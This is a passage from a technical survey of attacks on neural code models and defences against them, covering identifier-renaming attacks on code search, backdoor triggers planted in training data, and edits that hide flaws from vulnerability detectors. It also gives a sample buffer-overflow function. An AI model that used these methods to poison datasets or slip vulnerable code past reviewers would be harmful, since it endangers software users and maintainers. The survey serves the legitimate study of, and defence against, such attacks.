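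Trex and Asm2Vec are the most robust, which Uhm and colleagues attribute to their use of information about how programs run. Asm2Vec follows random paths through the control-flow graph, and Trex learns from short traces of emulated execution during pretraining. Trex needs no traces when it compares functions, which avoids the main drawback of embedding execution traces directly. These results don't show how well either model resists an attacker who searches for changes that fool it. In a smaller test, Uhm and colleagues searched for unused instructions that make unrelated functions look alike, and succeeded up to 100% of the time with about 15 added instructions on average.

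Capozzi and colleagues suggest several defences, such as randomly discarding some instructions before the comparison, designing features that are harder to manipulate, or training a separate detector for adversarial examples, but they tested none of them. Models could also rely less on the control-flow graph. *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection by Assessing and Deprioritizing Control Flow* (2024) examines how often the graph causes models to make errors and gives it less weight. BinShot's collapse suggests that leaving the graph out would be a mistake, at least for a model that relies on the order in which the blocks appear.

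## Searching for code by meaning

Clone detection and binary comparison start from a piece of code, but programmers more often start from a description of what the code should do, such as "sort a list by two keys". Neural code search embeds descriptions and code in the same space, so that a description and a matching function get similar vectors.

### Indexing, querying and scoring

Search models train contrastively on functions paired with their comments, which stand in for queries. After training, the search system embeds every function in its collection and stores the vectors. For each query, the system embeds the query, computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each stored vector, and returns the most similar functions. A query therefore needs only one run of the network, even if the collection holds millions of functions.

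The usual score for such a system is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each query has one correct function, and if that function comes up in place $r$, the query scores $1/r$. Suppose the correct functions for three queries come up in places 1, 2 and 10:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 53\%$$

If an attacker gets one irrelevant function to the top of each list, the correct functions move to places 2, 3 and 11, and the MRR drops to 31%. Most of that loss comes from the first query, because MRR gives the most weight to first place. Recall at 5, the share of queries whose correct function is in the top five, stays at 67%.

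Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Vulnerable Code Search* that large language models are too expensive to run on every candidate in a large collection, so industry still relies on embeddings for this step. Companies such as OpenAI and Voyage AI sell embedding models as a service. Coding assistants, such as agents that use CodeNib, also retrieve code before they write, so a misleading search result can end up in a program without anyone choosing it.

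### Renaming code to match a query

Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a particular piece of code, malicious or merely irrelevant, to come up for a particular query. The attacker has to get the code into the collection, for example by publishing a repository, but needs no access to the search model. Instead, the attacker uses a surrogate model and changes only the identifiers in the code.

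In one example, the query is "fastest way to load data" and the code is a Python method called `write_fits`, which writes a table to a file. The attack renames the method to `load_fast` and also renames its variables, giving several of them names that contain `data`, but the method still writes a table. The new names raise the code's similarity to the query from 0.26 to 0.68 on the surrogate, CodeT5+, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger that the attack never used.

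Pretrained models split names into tokens, so the attack replaces tokens within names. For a token $t$ and a candidate replacement $t'$, it estimates the change in similarity from the gradient, much as DAMP does for code2vec:

$$\text{influence}(t, t') = (e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top} \sum_{i \in P_t} \nabla_i\, \text{sim}(q, c)$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the two tokens' vectors, $P_t$ contains every position where $t$ occurs in that name, and $\nabla_i$ is the gradient of the similarity between query $q$ and code $c$ with respect to the vector at position $i$. Like DAMP's scores, this first-order estimate assumes the change is linear. It also ignores how replacements affect one another, so the attack can score them separately.

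The attack adds a bonus for tokens that resemble a word in the query:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t'} \Big[\, \text{influence}(t, t') + \alpha \max_{w \in q} e_w^{\top} e_{t'} \Big], \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Suppose `wraps` has an influence of 0.50 and `load` has 0.45. If their best dot products with a query word are 1 and 4, their totals are 0.60 and 0.85, so the attack picks `load`.

Three rules restrict the choice of new names. Every occurrence of a name must change in the same way, and different names must stay different. New names must also keep the style of the old ones, with at least as many underscores or capital letters. Without this last rule, the attack produces names like `preloadfastrab`. After five rounds of replacement, the attack keeps the version with the highest similarity on the surrogate, or the original if no version improved on it.

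Wang and colleagues parse each result again and argue that an unchanged syntax tree guarantees unchanged behaviour. However, if the attack renames a Python parameter to `len` in a function that also calls the built-in `len`, the tree keeps its shape but the call fails. The rules as stated don't exclude such clashes with names that the attack leaves alone, though these clashes are probably rare.

### Results on 20,000 pairs

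The main experiment used 20,000 query-code pairs, half from CosQA (Python) and half from CLARC (C++). Wang and colleagues attacked each pair with two surrogates, CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) and OASIS (1.5 billion parameters), whose training was meant to make it more robust. They then measured the effect on all four models, including Voyage-code-3, which is available only as a paid service. The table gives the mean rise in similarity, multiplied by 100.

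| Measured on | CosQA, made with CodeT5+ | CosQA, made with OASIS | CLARC, made with CodeT5+ | CLARC, made with OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 12.8 |
| OASIS | 18.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 28.4 | 24.7 | 15.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 8.8 |

Similarity rose in 94% to 99% of pairs, depending on the models and the dataset. CodeT5+, the small surrogate, worked better throughout. Examples made with it misled even OASIS more than examples made with OASIS itself. Each CodeT5+ example took about three seconds to make on a single graphics card.

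Further tests gave similar results on CodeSearchNet and in Java, JavaScript and Go. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of the query. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the queries, and most of the effect remained, even though about 41% of the tokens in the CosQA paraphrases were new. On Voyage-code-3, for example, the mean rise was 25.2 instead of 27.1. The effect shrank more for Nomic-embed-code on C++, from 24.7 to 17.4.

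Two earlier attacks, adapted to code search for comparison, raised similarity less than the transferred examples did. DAMP, run directly on OASIS, raised it by 10.5, compared with 18.7 for examples transferred from CodeT5+ on the same 1,000 pairs. On Voyage-code-3, CodeAttack, a query-based attack, raised it by 5.2 and needed 10.8 million calls to the service. The transferred examples raised it by 28.0, with one call each to check the result.

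### What "up to 77%" means

The paper's abstract claims that the attack degrades MRR by up to 77%, meaning percentage points. On CosQA, the MRR of Nomic-embed-code dropped from 83.0% to 6.0%. In relative terms, the four models lost between 89% and 98% of their MRR in this test, which is more than the abstract's figure suggests.

However, the test strongly favours the attacker. Each query had its own pool of 500 functions, and the attack rewrote 10% of the irrelevant ones, about 50, to match that query. If all 50 outrank the correct function, it can't place higher than 51st. With only five rewritten functions per query, MRR fell by 44 to 54 points.

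The damage also varied a lot between datasets. The next table compares the mean rise in similarity (again from CodeT5+) with the gap an irrelevant function has to close, which is how much more similar correct functions are to a query, on average, than irrelevant ones.

| Model | CosQA: rise / gap | CosQA: MRR | CLARC: rise / gap | CLARC: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 / 33.6 | 74.1% → 1.8% | 26.6 / 27.1 | 58.8% → 2.2% |
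| OASIS | 18.2 / 21.4 | 80.6% → 6.0% | 13.1 / 31.2 | 86.5% → 66.0% |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 / 39.8 | 83.0% → 6.0% | 24.7 / 48.3 | 86.2% → 56.0% |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 / 33.6 | 87.1% → 9.5% | 14.0 / 33.9 | 86.9% → 61.3% |

On CosQA, the attack closes at least 80% of the average gap on every model, and search performance collapses. On CLARC, it closes about half of the gap or less on the three models it wasn't made for, which still rank the correct function first for about half of the queries. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to larger gaps on CLARC. Voyage-code-3's gap is almost the same on both datasets, however, so for that model the smaller rise must be responsible.

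A real collection serves all queries at once, so Wang and colleagues also built a shared collection of 500 functions for 20 queries and added one adversarial function per query. They did not run this test on Voyage-code-3. MRR fell by 38 points on CodeT5+, 12 on OASIS and 14 on Nomic-embed-code, while recall at 5 didn't change on the two larger models. MRR would fall by about 12 points if five of the 20 correct functions slipped from first place to second. When each adversarial function targeted two or four queries, MRR fell by only 4 to 9 points on all three models.

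These figures measure the harm to the correct answer. The attacker cares more about how high the adversarial function ranks, and second place may be enough, since a programmer may look at several results and an assistant may retrieve several. The results of the shared-collection test don't include that rank. This test is the more realistic of the two, but it has only 20 queries.

### Language models that read the candidates

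A search system could have a language model read the top candidates before choosing one. Wang and colleagues tested this with RepoQA, where a model has to pick, from a set of functions, the one that matches a detailed description. They replaced two of the irrelevant functions with adversarial ones made using CodeT5+.

| Accuracy | Python | C++ | Java | Rust | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
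| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% → 81% | 92% → 70% | 94% → 73% | 92% → 78% | 99% → 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95% → 79% | 92% → 72% | 95% → 77% | 95% → 80% | 98% → 82% |

Both models received the full code, yet names still misled them in 14% to 22% of cases. Without the style rule, the attack lowered their accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, presumably because the models give less weight to strange names. The attack on the embedding models did not need the rule and was slightly stronger without it.

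Names can also influence what a coding agent writes. *NameTrap* (2026) reports that variable names chosen to steer six agents towards insecure code succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random names.

### Why these examples transfer

Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that the adversarial examples DAMP made for one graph network worked on another. In code search, however, examples made on a small model work on almost every other model. Wang and colleagues' experiments allow a partial test of several possible explanations for this difference.

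The adapted version of DAMP also produced examples that transferred, so the method of attack isn't the reason for the transfer. Examples made on OASIS raised similarity by 10.5 on OASIS itself, 10.8 on CodeT5+, 12.7 on Voyage-code-3 and 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code.

Attacks don't need a shared tokenizer to transfer between models either. OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 split text in nearly the same way, with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. CodeT5+ has a different vocabulary of about 32,000, yet it was the better surrogate for all three.

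Part of the difference comes from the definition of success. An adversarial example for a classifier transfers only if it changes the second model's answer, whereas any rise in similarity counts in the main search experiment. On CLARC, similarity to the query rose on Voyage-code-3 in nearly 99% of pairs, but the model still ranked most correct functions near the top. On CosQA, however, the transferred examples pushed the correct functions down in the ranking, so the attack also transfers by the stricter standard.

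The best-supported explanation is that the query gives every model the same target. All search models learn to match words in a query with names in code, so a name that contains `load` is likely to help on any of them. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time and measured the rise in similarity on CosQA:

| Version of the attack | On CodeT5+ (surrogate) | On Nomic-embed-code |
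|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| No gradient, only resemblance to query words | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| Gradient, no bonus for query words | 30.9 | 22.7 |

Choosing names that resemble the query, without using the gradient, achieves 90% of the full attack's effect on Nomic-embed-code. The bonus for query words matters more on the new model than on the surrogate, as we would expect if the words transfer better than the gradient. The gradient alone still has a substantial effect, perhaps because it often leads to the same words. In 83% of cases, the token the full attack chose was among the 20 best by influence alone.

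The variable misuse task has no equivalent of these words. The name `scsqbhj`, which misled the GGNN, has no meaning that a second network could also have learned. In code2vec, even giving a variable the same name as the target seldom worked, because the model has separate, unrelated vectors for names in the code and names it predicts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may also transfer between search models because the models' pretraining data overlap, but too few developers disclose their data to check this. One could instead train two search models on separate collections and see whether examples still transfer between them.

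The models' reliance on names is understandable, since most programmers choose names that describe what their code does. A person skimming search results would also expect `load_fast` to load something. A search model that didn't use names would be much worse at matching descriptions with code.

### Training against renamed code

Wang and colleagues tried to make CodeT5+ resist the attack by fine-tuning it with adversarial functions as wrong answers. They trained one version only on these examples and another on a mix of these examples and ordinary CosQA data.

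| CodeT5+ | MRR | Recall at 5 | Rise, old attack | Rise, from OASIS | Rise, new attack on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 88.0% | 39.9 | 22.3 | – |
| Adversarial examples only | 34.1% | 42.6% | −22.7 | −15.7 | 7.1 |
| Mixed | 72.3% | 89.4% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

The first version resists every attack but finds the correct function less than half as often. Similarity even falls for adversarial functions made before the fine-tuning, so the model may have learned to give lower scores to code whose names closely match the query. That would also explain its poor search results.

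The mixed version resists the old attack, but when the attacker recomputes the attack with the new weights, similarity rises by 34.7, almost as much as before the defence. The new examples also transfer, raising similarity by 29.9 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.6 on Voyage-code-3. As with code2seq and STRATA, training protected the model against the examples it was trained on but not against new ones from the same family of edits. A defender who tested only against the old attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence solved the problem without drawbacks.

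### Planting a trigger in the training data

In a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning, the attacker plants training examples that teach the model to react to a trigger, a pattern the attacker can later put into any code. The model behaves normally on code without the trigger. Since search models train on public repositories, anyone can try to contribute such examples.

Two of the researchers behind the k-adversary, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), tested this on method naming in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*. Their trigger was a piece of dead code:

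```python
if random() < 0: print("fail")
```

Researchers added a trigger to copies of training methods and changed the name of each copy to `create entry`. When these copies made up 1% of the training set, the trigger made seq2seq and code2seq predict `create entry` for 93.6% to 99.9% of test methods. Accuracy on ordinary methods hardly changed. A trigger that varied from copy to copy, with random conditions and messages, worked almost as well. Training the models to put the word `new` in front of the correct name was much harder. With 10% poisoned data, this worked for 59% to 70% of Java methods and only about 17% of Python ones.

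In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied a backdoor attack to code search. They picked a word that is common in queries, such as "file", and added a trigger to training functions whose descriptions contain that word. The trigger was a loop containing a logging statement that never runs. The model learns to associate the loop with the word "file". The attacker then publishes flawed code that contains the loop, such as a function that never closes its file, and the model ranks it higher for any query about files.

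They measured the effect by the triggered function's position as a share of the whole list, so place 50 out of 1,000 is 5%. Every function started out near the middle. These are the results for "file":

| Model | MRR before the attack | Position before | 1.6% of data poisoned | 6.2% poisoned | In top five at 6.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 19% | 50.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 73.0% |
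| Transformer | 58% | 48.9% | 21.5% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeBERT | 93% | 43.8% | 45.3% | 29.1% | 0% |

The attack works best on the model that is worst at search. Wan and colleagues credit CodeBERT's resistance to its pretraining, but that resistance depends on the target word. With "data" as the target and 5.1% of the data poisoned, triggered functions reached an average position of 13.8% on CodeBERT. CodeBERT's results also fluctuate with the amount of poisoned data. With the varying trigger, raising the poisoned share from 4.7% to 6.2% moved triggered functions down the results, from an average position of 24.2% to 38.0%.

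The highest poisoning rates would be hard to achieve. Wan and colleagues used between 10,000 and 26,000 poisoned examples in a Python corpus of about 457,000. They suggest that an attacker could publish these examples in a repository and use fake accounts to make it look popular. A developer who removed near-duplicates or limited the number of functions per repository would presumably discard most of them.

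### Hiding the trigger in a name

A loop that runs zero times looks odd in a three-line function, so *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead makes a short addition to one identifier, such as changing `function` to `function_aux`. Its attack, BadCode, chooses additions that are already common in code about the target word but not in code about other frequent words. For "file", these include `rb` and `wb`, Python's codes for reading and writing binary files. Random additions hardly worked, because the model had no existing association to build on.

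With 5% to 12% of the training data poisoned, BadCode moved functions from an average of 47% of the way down the search results to 11% on CodeBERT and CodeT5, while the fixed dead-code trigger moved them to 28%. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for ordinary searches barely changed. When 1.6% of the training data was poisoned, functions targeting the word "file" reached 31.6% on CodeBERT.

A position of 11% is about 110th in a list of 1,000 functions, and only 1.6% of the functions reached the top five. The attack is more useful for code that already fits the query. When Sun and colleagues started with functions ranked 11th, 40% reached the top five. In their example, a function with a known security flaw moved from 13th to first for a query about checking whether a URI is valid.

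Unlike a backdoor, the renaming attack of Wang and colleagues requires no influence over training, and it often makes irrelevant code rank above the correct answer. Once a backdoor is in place, however, the same small addition works in any code and for any query containing the target word, without further computation.

The name trigger was also much harder for people to spot. Sun and colleagues showed 100 functions, 25 of them with a trigger, to six computer science students who had learned about backdoors in images or text. The students identified the varying dead-code trigger with an F1 of 0.87 to 0.98, but BadCode's name triggers with an F1 of only 0.35 to 0.46. They found 32% to 40% of BadCode's triggers. Of the functions they marked as poisoned, 38% to 55% were, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

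Other researchers have extended this work. *BadCS* (2023) attacks four search models, and *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) uses behaviour-preserving rewrites of the code as triggers.

### Finding poisoned examples

A compiler could remove some dead-code triggers, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that even a simple condition can prevent this. For example, the widely used Clang compiler doesn't detect that `sin(x) < -2` is always false. They instead looked for traces of the backdoor in the model's vectors, using spectral signatures, a method from image recognition.

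The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and computes a vector $R(x)$ for each training example. A trigger that strongly affects the output should move the vectors of all poisoned examples in a similar direction. The method therefore finds the directions in which the vectors vary most and scores each example by how far it lies from the average $\bar R$ along them:

$$s(x) = \big\lVert (R(x) - \bar R)\,V^{\top} \big\rVert_2$$

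The rows of $V$ are the chosen directions. The original method uses one, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi use ten because one was often not enough for code. The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and trains a new model.

The choice of vector matters as much as the number of directions. The encoder's output worked best for seq2seq. For code2seq, that output is a plain average over all paths and hides the trigger, so the vectors from the attention step worked better. These are the results on Java with the better vector for each model:

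| Model and trigger | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples removed | Backdoor success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 99.9% → 0% |
| seq2seq, varying | 1% | 3.9% | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| seq2seq, varying | 5% | 99.9% | 99.9% → 0% |
| code2seq, fixed | 1% | 64.5% | 93.6% → 88.6% |
| code2seq, fixed | 5% | 96.9% | 97.4% → 2.2% |
| code2seq, varying | 5% | 96.0% | 96.9% → 31.6% |

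The method works well when many examples are poisoned but can fail when few are, so an attacker who expects it would do better to plant fewer. Removal also has to be almost complete. In the last row, about 1,000 poisoned examples remained among roughly half a million, and the trigger still worked nearly a third of the time.

In code search, detection of poisoned examples fails almost entirely. Wan and colleagues concluded that spectral signatures were not yet effective against their attack. Sun and colleagues found that spectral signatures flagged 5% to 9% of the poisoned examples and 7% to 10% of the clean ones, no better than picking examples at random. A second method, which splits the vectors into two clusters, did no better. This was true even of the dead-code triggers that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had usually caught.

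One likely reason is that poisoned functions in code search keep their true descriptions, so their vectors can stay close to those of the original functions. With BadCode's triggers, an unpoisoned CodeBERT gives the original and edited versions of a function a similarity above 0.99. In method naming, each poisoned example has the wrong name `create entry`, and the model has to treat it very differently from the original to predict that name.

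The detectors may also have been weaker, because Wan and colleagues used only one direction, and Sun and colleagues cite the same original method. Repeating their experiments with ten directions would show how much of the failure is due to weaker detectors.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) focuses on triggers in names, on the grounds that people and analysis tools can easily find dead code. Cleaning one's own training data may not be enough. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* describes an attack that poisons the pretrained encoder, so a developer who fine-tunes it on clean data still ends up with a backdoor.

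## Detecting vulnerabilities with fine-tuned encoders

A vulnerability detector labels a function as vulnerable or safe. *NatGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants to plant a flaw in an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and the maintainers may run a detector before they accept it. The attacker therefore edits the code until the detector labels it safe, while keeping the flaw.

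### A missing bounds check

This C function copies a name from a network packet:

```c
int read_name(const char *packet, int len) {
    char name[32];
    memcpy(name, packet, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    return store_name(name);
}
```

The array `name` has room for 32 bytes, but nothing limits `len`. Someone who sends a longer packet can overwrite the memory behind the array and perhaps take over the program. One line before the copy fixes this:

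```c
    if (len < 0 || len >= 32) return -1;
```

To classify both versions correctly for the right reason, a detector has to represent the size of the array, the number of bytes `memcpy` writes, and the possible values of `len` at that point. If the check used `len > 32` instead, a packet of exactly 32 bytes would pass, and the line after the copy would write one byte past the end. That version is still vulnerable, although it differs from the fix by one character. A detector that has only learned that `memcpy` and `packet` are common in vulnerable code would flag all three versions.

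### From code fragments to whole functions

VulDeePecker, from 2018, classifies fragments of a program instead of whole functions. It finds calls to risky library functions such as `memcpy` and collects the lines connected to them by data flow into "code gadgets". A bidirectional LSTM then labels each gadget. VulDeePecker also replaces the programmer's names with symbols such as `VAR1`, so renaming a variable does not affect its output.

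Later detectors take a whole function as input. Devign (2019) builds a graph that combines the function's syntax tree with control flow, data flow and token order. Each node starts with a code for its type and a word2vec vector for its text, and a gated graph neural network passes messages between the nodes. ReVeal has a similar design, but its loss function also pulls the vectors of vulnerable functions together and away from those of safe ones.

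Wu and colleagues trace the field's later move to pretrained transformers. LineVul runs CodeBERT directly on the source text, with a classifier on top. ReGVD uses GraphCodeBERT to compute the starting vectors for a graph network. Both keep the programmer's identifiers, which VulDeePecker had removed.

Many studies use the Devign dataset, which contains 27,318 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. About 54% of the functions are labeled "safe", so a detector that always answered "safe" would be about 54% accurate. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* reports an accuracy of about 64% for both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

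### ALERT, a search through plausible names

The same paper introduced ALERT, a black-box attack that gives variables new but plausible names. In one example, the earlier attack MHM misleads the detector by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT succeeds with `queue`.

ALERT collects candidate names in three steps:

1. It splits a variable's name into tokens and has the pretrained encoder predict other tokens that would fit in their place. It does this wherever the variable occurs.
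2. It combines these tokens into new names and compares their vectors, computed in context, with the vector of the original name. Of 60 candidates per occurrence, it keeps the 30 with the highest cosine similarity.
3. It discards keywords and invalid names.

Next, ALERT decides which variable to rename first. Let $M(c)[y]$ be the model's probability for the correct label $y$ of program $c$, and let $c^*_{-i}$ be the program with the name at position $i$ replaced by an "unknown" symbol. The importance of that position is

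$$IS_i = M(c)[y] - M(c^*_{-i})[y],$$

and a variable's importance is the sum over all its occurrences. A greedy search starts with the most important variable and tries every candidate name. If none changes the label, the search keeps the name that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next variable.

Suppose the detector gives `read_name` a probability of 0.80 of being vulnerable. The greedy search might rename `len` to `size`, lowering the probability to 0.66, then `name` to `label` (0.57) and finally `packet` to `data` (0.53), and still fail to change the prediction. Perhaps `count` would have worked better than `size` with `label`, but the greedy search had already chosen `size`. ALERT then starts a genetic search, a form of evolutionary attack. Its first population has one version of the program for each variable, with only that variable renamed, using the best replacement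 found for it.

The paper compares ALERT with a version of MHM that had to choose from the same plausible names. The table also gives clean accuracy:

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | MHM, plausible names | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 63.8% | 35.7% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 63.7% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 97.0% | 20.1% | 27.8% |
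| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97.4% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90.4% | 19.3% | 35.8% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89.5% | 32.1% | 61.5% |

The greedy search accounts for most of the attack's successes, with success rates of 49.4% and 72.0% on the two vulnerability detectors when used alone. GraphCodeBERT is much harder to mislead than CodeBERT in clone detection but easier to mislead in the other two tasks, so the data flow in its input does not consistently protect it.

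The success rates include label changes from vulnerable to safe, which an attacker needs in order to hide a flaw, and changes from safe to vulnerable, which only cause false alarms.

After adversarial training, which added ALERT's examples to the training data, the two detectors correctly classified 88% and 89% of the earlier adversarial examples. But ALERT had made those examples for the original models. As with the similar defence in code search, a proper test would run the attack again on the retrained models.

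### The dispute over naturalness

Four programmers rated ALERT's new names in 100 short C functions. They saw each original function next to its edited version, with the changes highlighted, and scored how natural the new name looked and how well it preserved the original meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, ALERT's names averaged close to 4, and those of the original MHM averaged 1.86.

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, came to a very different conclusion. They had GPT-4 rate adversarial examples on a similar scale. ALERT's examples against a CodeBERT vulnerability detector averaged only 1.40, and 96% of them scored 1 or 2. Six programmers also rated examples from the study. GPT-4's score matched theirs for 49% of ALERT's examples and was within one point for 90%, so the low scores aren't just a quirk of GPT-4.

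In one example, an attack changes `swapBlank` to `swapBlace`, which isn't a word, and renames a method from `copy` to `create`. Renaming a method can make an example invalid as well as unnatural, because the program breaks if other code still calls the method by its old name. ALERT avoids this problem by renaming only local variables.

Differences between the two studies could explain part of the gap. Mu and colleagues used the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of Java test programs, instead of C functions from real projects. They also told GPT-4 that the edited code was adversarial, which may have lowered its scores. A fairer comparison would mix in harmless renamings made by programmers, without telling the raters which were which.

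CodeBERT's clean accuracy on this benchmark was 98.9%, and ALERT succeeded on only 1.67% of the programs that CodeBERT had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% on the Devign data. MHM, which could use implausible names, succeeded 41.9% of the time. The detector was therefore still sensitive to names, but restricting the attacker to plausible ones made nearly every attack fail. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* also found a trade-off between effectiveness and naturalness, and measured an average success rate of only 20.3% for ALERT over three tasks.

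### Filtering out strange names

Mu and colleagues used their finding to build a defence called EP-Shield. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 50,000 of GPT-4's ratings and on 46,000 examples in which GPT-4 had replaced adversarial names with better ones. EP-Shield can flag code with suspicious names or rename the variables before the code reaches the detector. Renaming restored CodeBERT's correct answer for 97.3% of ALERT's examples, compared with 92.4% for adversarial training. It also restored the correct answer for 99.5% of the examples from RNNS, an attack EP-Shield wasn't trained on.

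When the filter rejects every program with a score of 1 or 2, it also rejects 3.9% of unedited programs from the vulnerability data. For a project that receives 10,000 functions, ten of which an attacker has edited, that means about 390 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. Rejecting scores of 3 as well raises the false alarm rate to 7.3%.

GPT-4 had the original program for comparison when it gave those low scores, but a defender sees only the submitted code. Mu and colleagues change the instructions for this situation, but the task is harder because `queue` is strange only to someone who knows that the variable used to be called `buffer`. An attacker could also run EP-Shield before submitting the code and discard the names it flags, much as they could avoid the outlier detector for code2vec.

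### NatGVD: rewriting conditions and loops

A filter for names can't catch an attack that doesn't touch them. NatGVD leaves all existing names alone and rewrites conditions, loops and assignments. For example, it negates a condition and swaps the two branches:

```c
if (ready) send(p); else wait(p);
if (!ready) wait(p); else send(p);
```

It also turns for-loops into while-loops and back, splits a condition that contains "and" or "or" into separate `if` statements, swaps the two sides of a comparison, and breaks a long calculation into steps. Rath and colleagues chose these edits because they change a program's graph, which renaming hardly affects.

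The attack uses only the detector's label, not its confidence. It generates and submits every edited version that its rules allow. For UniXcoder, 178 functions gave 1,881 versions with one edit and 26,947 with several, or about 160 per function. Rath and colleagues measure the evasion rate, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector catches before the edits but misses afterwards. The evasion rate excludes false alarms, which ALERT's success rate includes.

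| Detector | Input | Test data | One edit | All combinations tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | Graph | Devign | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Graph with GraphCodeBERT vectors | Devign | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Devign | Graph | Devign | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| UniXcoder | Tokens, pretrained with syntax trees | BigVul | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | Tokens | BigVul | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Negating a condition was the only edit that misled each of the five detectors at least some of the time. Used alone, it had a success rate of 49% against ReVeal but under 2% against LineVul.

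The rates seem to cover only functions that NatGVD could edit. UniXcoder's 13.5%, for instance, is 24 of the 178 functions. The edits could be applied to only 31% to 63% of the vulnerable functions that each model had caught, so an attacker could probably hide a much smaller share of all caught functions than the rates in the table.

Rath and colleagues conclude that graph-based detectors are more accurate but less robust. Their comparison doesn't show that the graph-based detectors are less robust, because the three graph networks were tested on one dataset and the two transformers on another. BigVul, the dataset used for the transformers, contains many duplicates, and a model that has memorised a function may still recognise it after a small change.

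All the edited functions from the Devign data compiled, and two of the researchers found no change in behaviour in a sample of 100. Ten programmers and students agreed that the edits looked natural, but they judged short examples of single edits. The complete edited functions were on average twice as long as the originals, and a reviewer would more likely question a function that had doubled in length than one with a negated condition.

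The researchers also tested two defences. A majority vote of the three graph networks lowered the evasion rate to 16.9%, but produced 56% more false alarms than ReGVD alone. Adversarial training of ReGVD lowered the rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but nearly doubled the training set. This second test covered only 40 functions, with evasions falling from 19 to three, and used the same kinds of edit as the training.

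### HogVul: names and structure together

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HogVul*, combine renaming with changes to loops and branches. To choose the names, they use particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 20 versions of the program and improves them over at most 20 rounds. Each version, or particle, remembers the best set of names it has had so far, and all the particles share the best set found by any of them. The pull on a particle to change its names is

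$$V_{t+1} = \omega V_t + C_1(G_{local} - X_t) + C_2(G_{global} - X_t),$$

where $X_t$ stands for its current names, $G_{local}$ for its own best set and $G_{global}$ for the shared best set. The term $\omega V_t$ carries over part of the previous pull. Because names can't change by degrees, HogVul converts the pull on each variable into a probability of changing its name, $1/(1+e^{-V})$. Early rounds give more weight to a particle's own best set and later rounds more weight to the shared one.

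If the search stops making progress, HogVul switches to structural edits, such as replacing `while (1)` with `for (;;)`, and later back to renaming. Each part of the search continues from the best program the other has found.

The table compares HogVul with ALERT and with DIP, an attack that inserts dead code. Each cell gives the success rates of ALERT, DIP and HogVul, in that order.

| Dataset | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
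|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 78% / 60% / 90% | 79% / 49% / 92% | 82% / 53% / 97% |
| DiverseVul | 45% / 68% / 81% | 46% / 60% / 82% | 60% / 75% / 97% |
| BigVul | 56% / 68% / 75% | 56% / 56% / 90% | 48% / 72% / 85% |
| D2A | 48% / 72% / 90% | 59% / 36% / 91% | 68% / 84% / 96% |

The paper's abstract gives HogVul's average improvement over earlier methods as 26.05%. This figure is the difference in percentage points between HogVul and the average of ALERT and DIP on the first three datasets. Against the better of the two in each case, the improvement is about 17 points. A newer attack, SLODA, did better than HogVul against CodeBERT on the Devign data, succeeding on 91.5% of functions compared with HogVul's 87.8%.

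Such success rates can hardly be compared across papers. ALERT's success rate on the same dataset and encoder was 53.6% in the original paper and 78.4% in tests by Yang and colleagues. This 25-point gap is larger than most of HogVul's leads over its better rival. It could come from separately fine-tuned copies of CodeBERT or from differences in how long the search ran.

Some of the edits may also break the code. HogVul turns a for-loop into a while-loop by moving the increment to the end of the body, which is safe only if the body contains no `continue`. In the paper's example of DIP, the attack adds a variable of type `string` to a C function, but C has no such type, so the result wouldn't normally compile.

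### Wrong labels and copied functions

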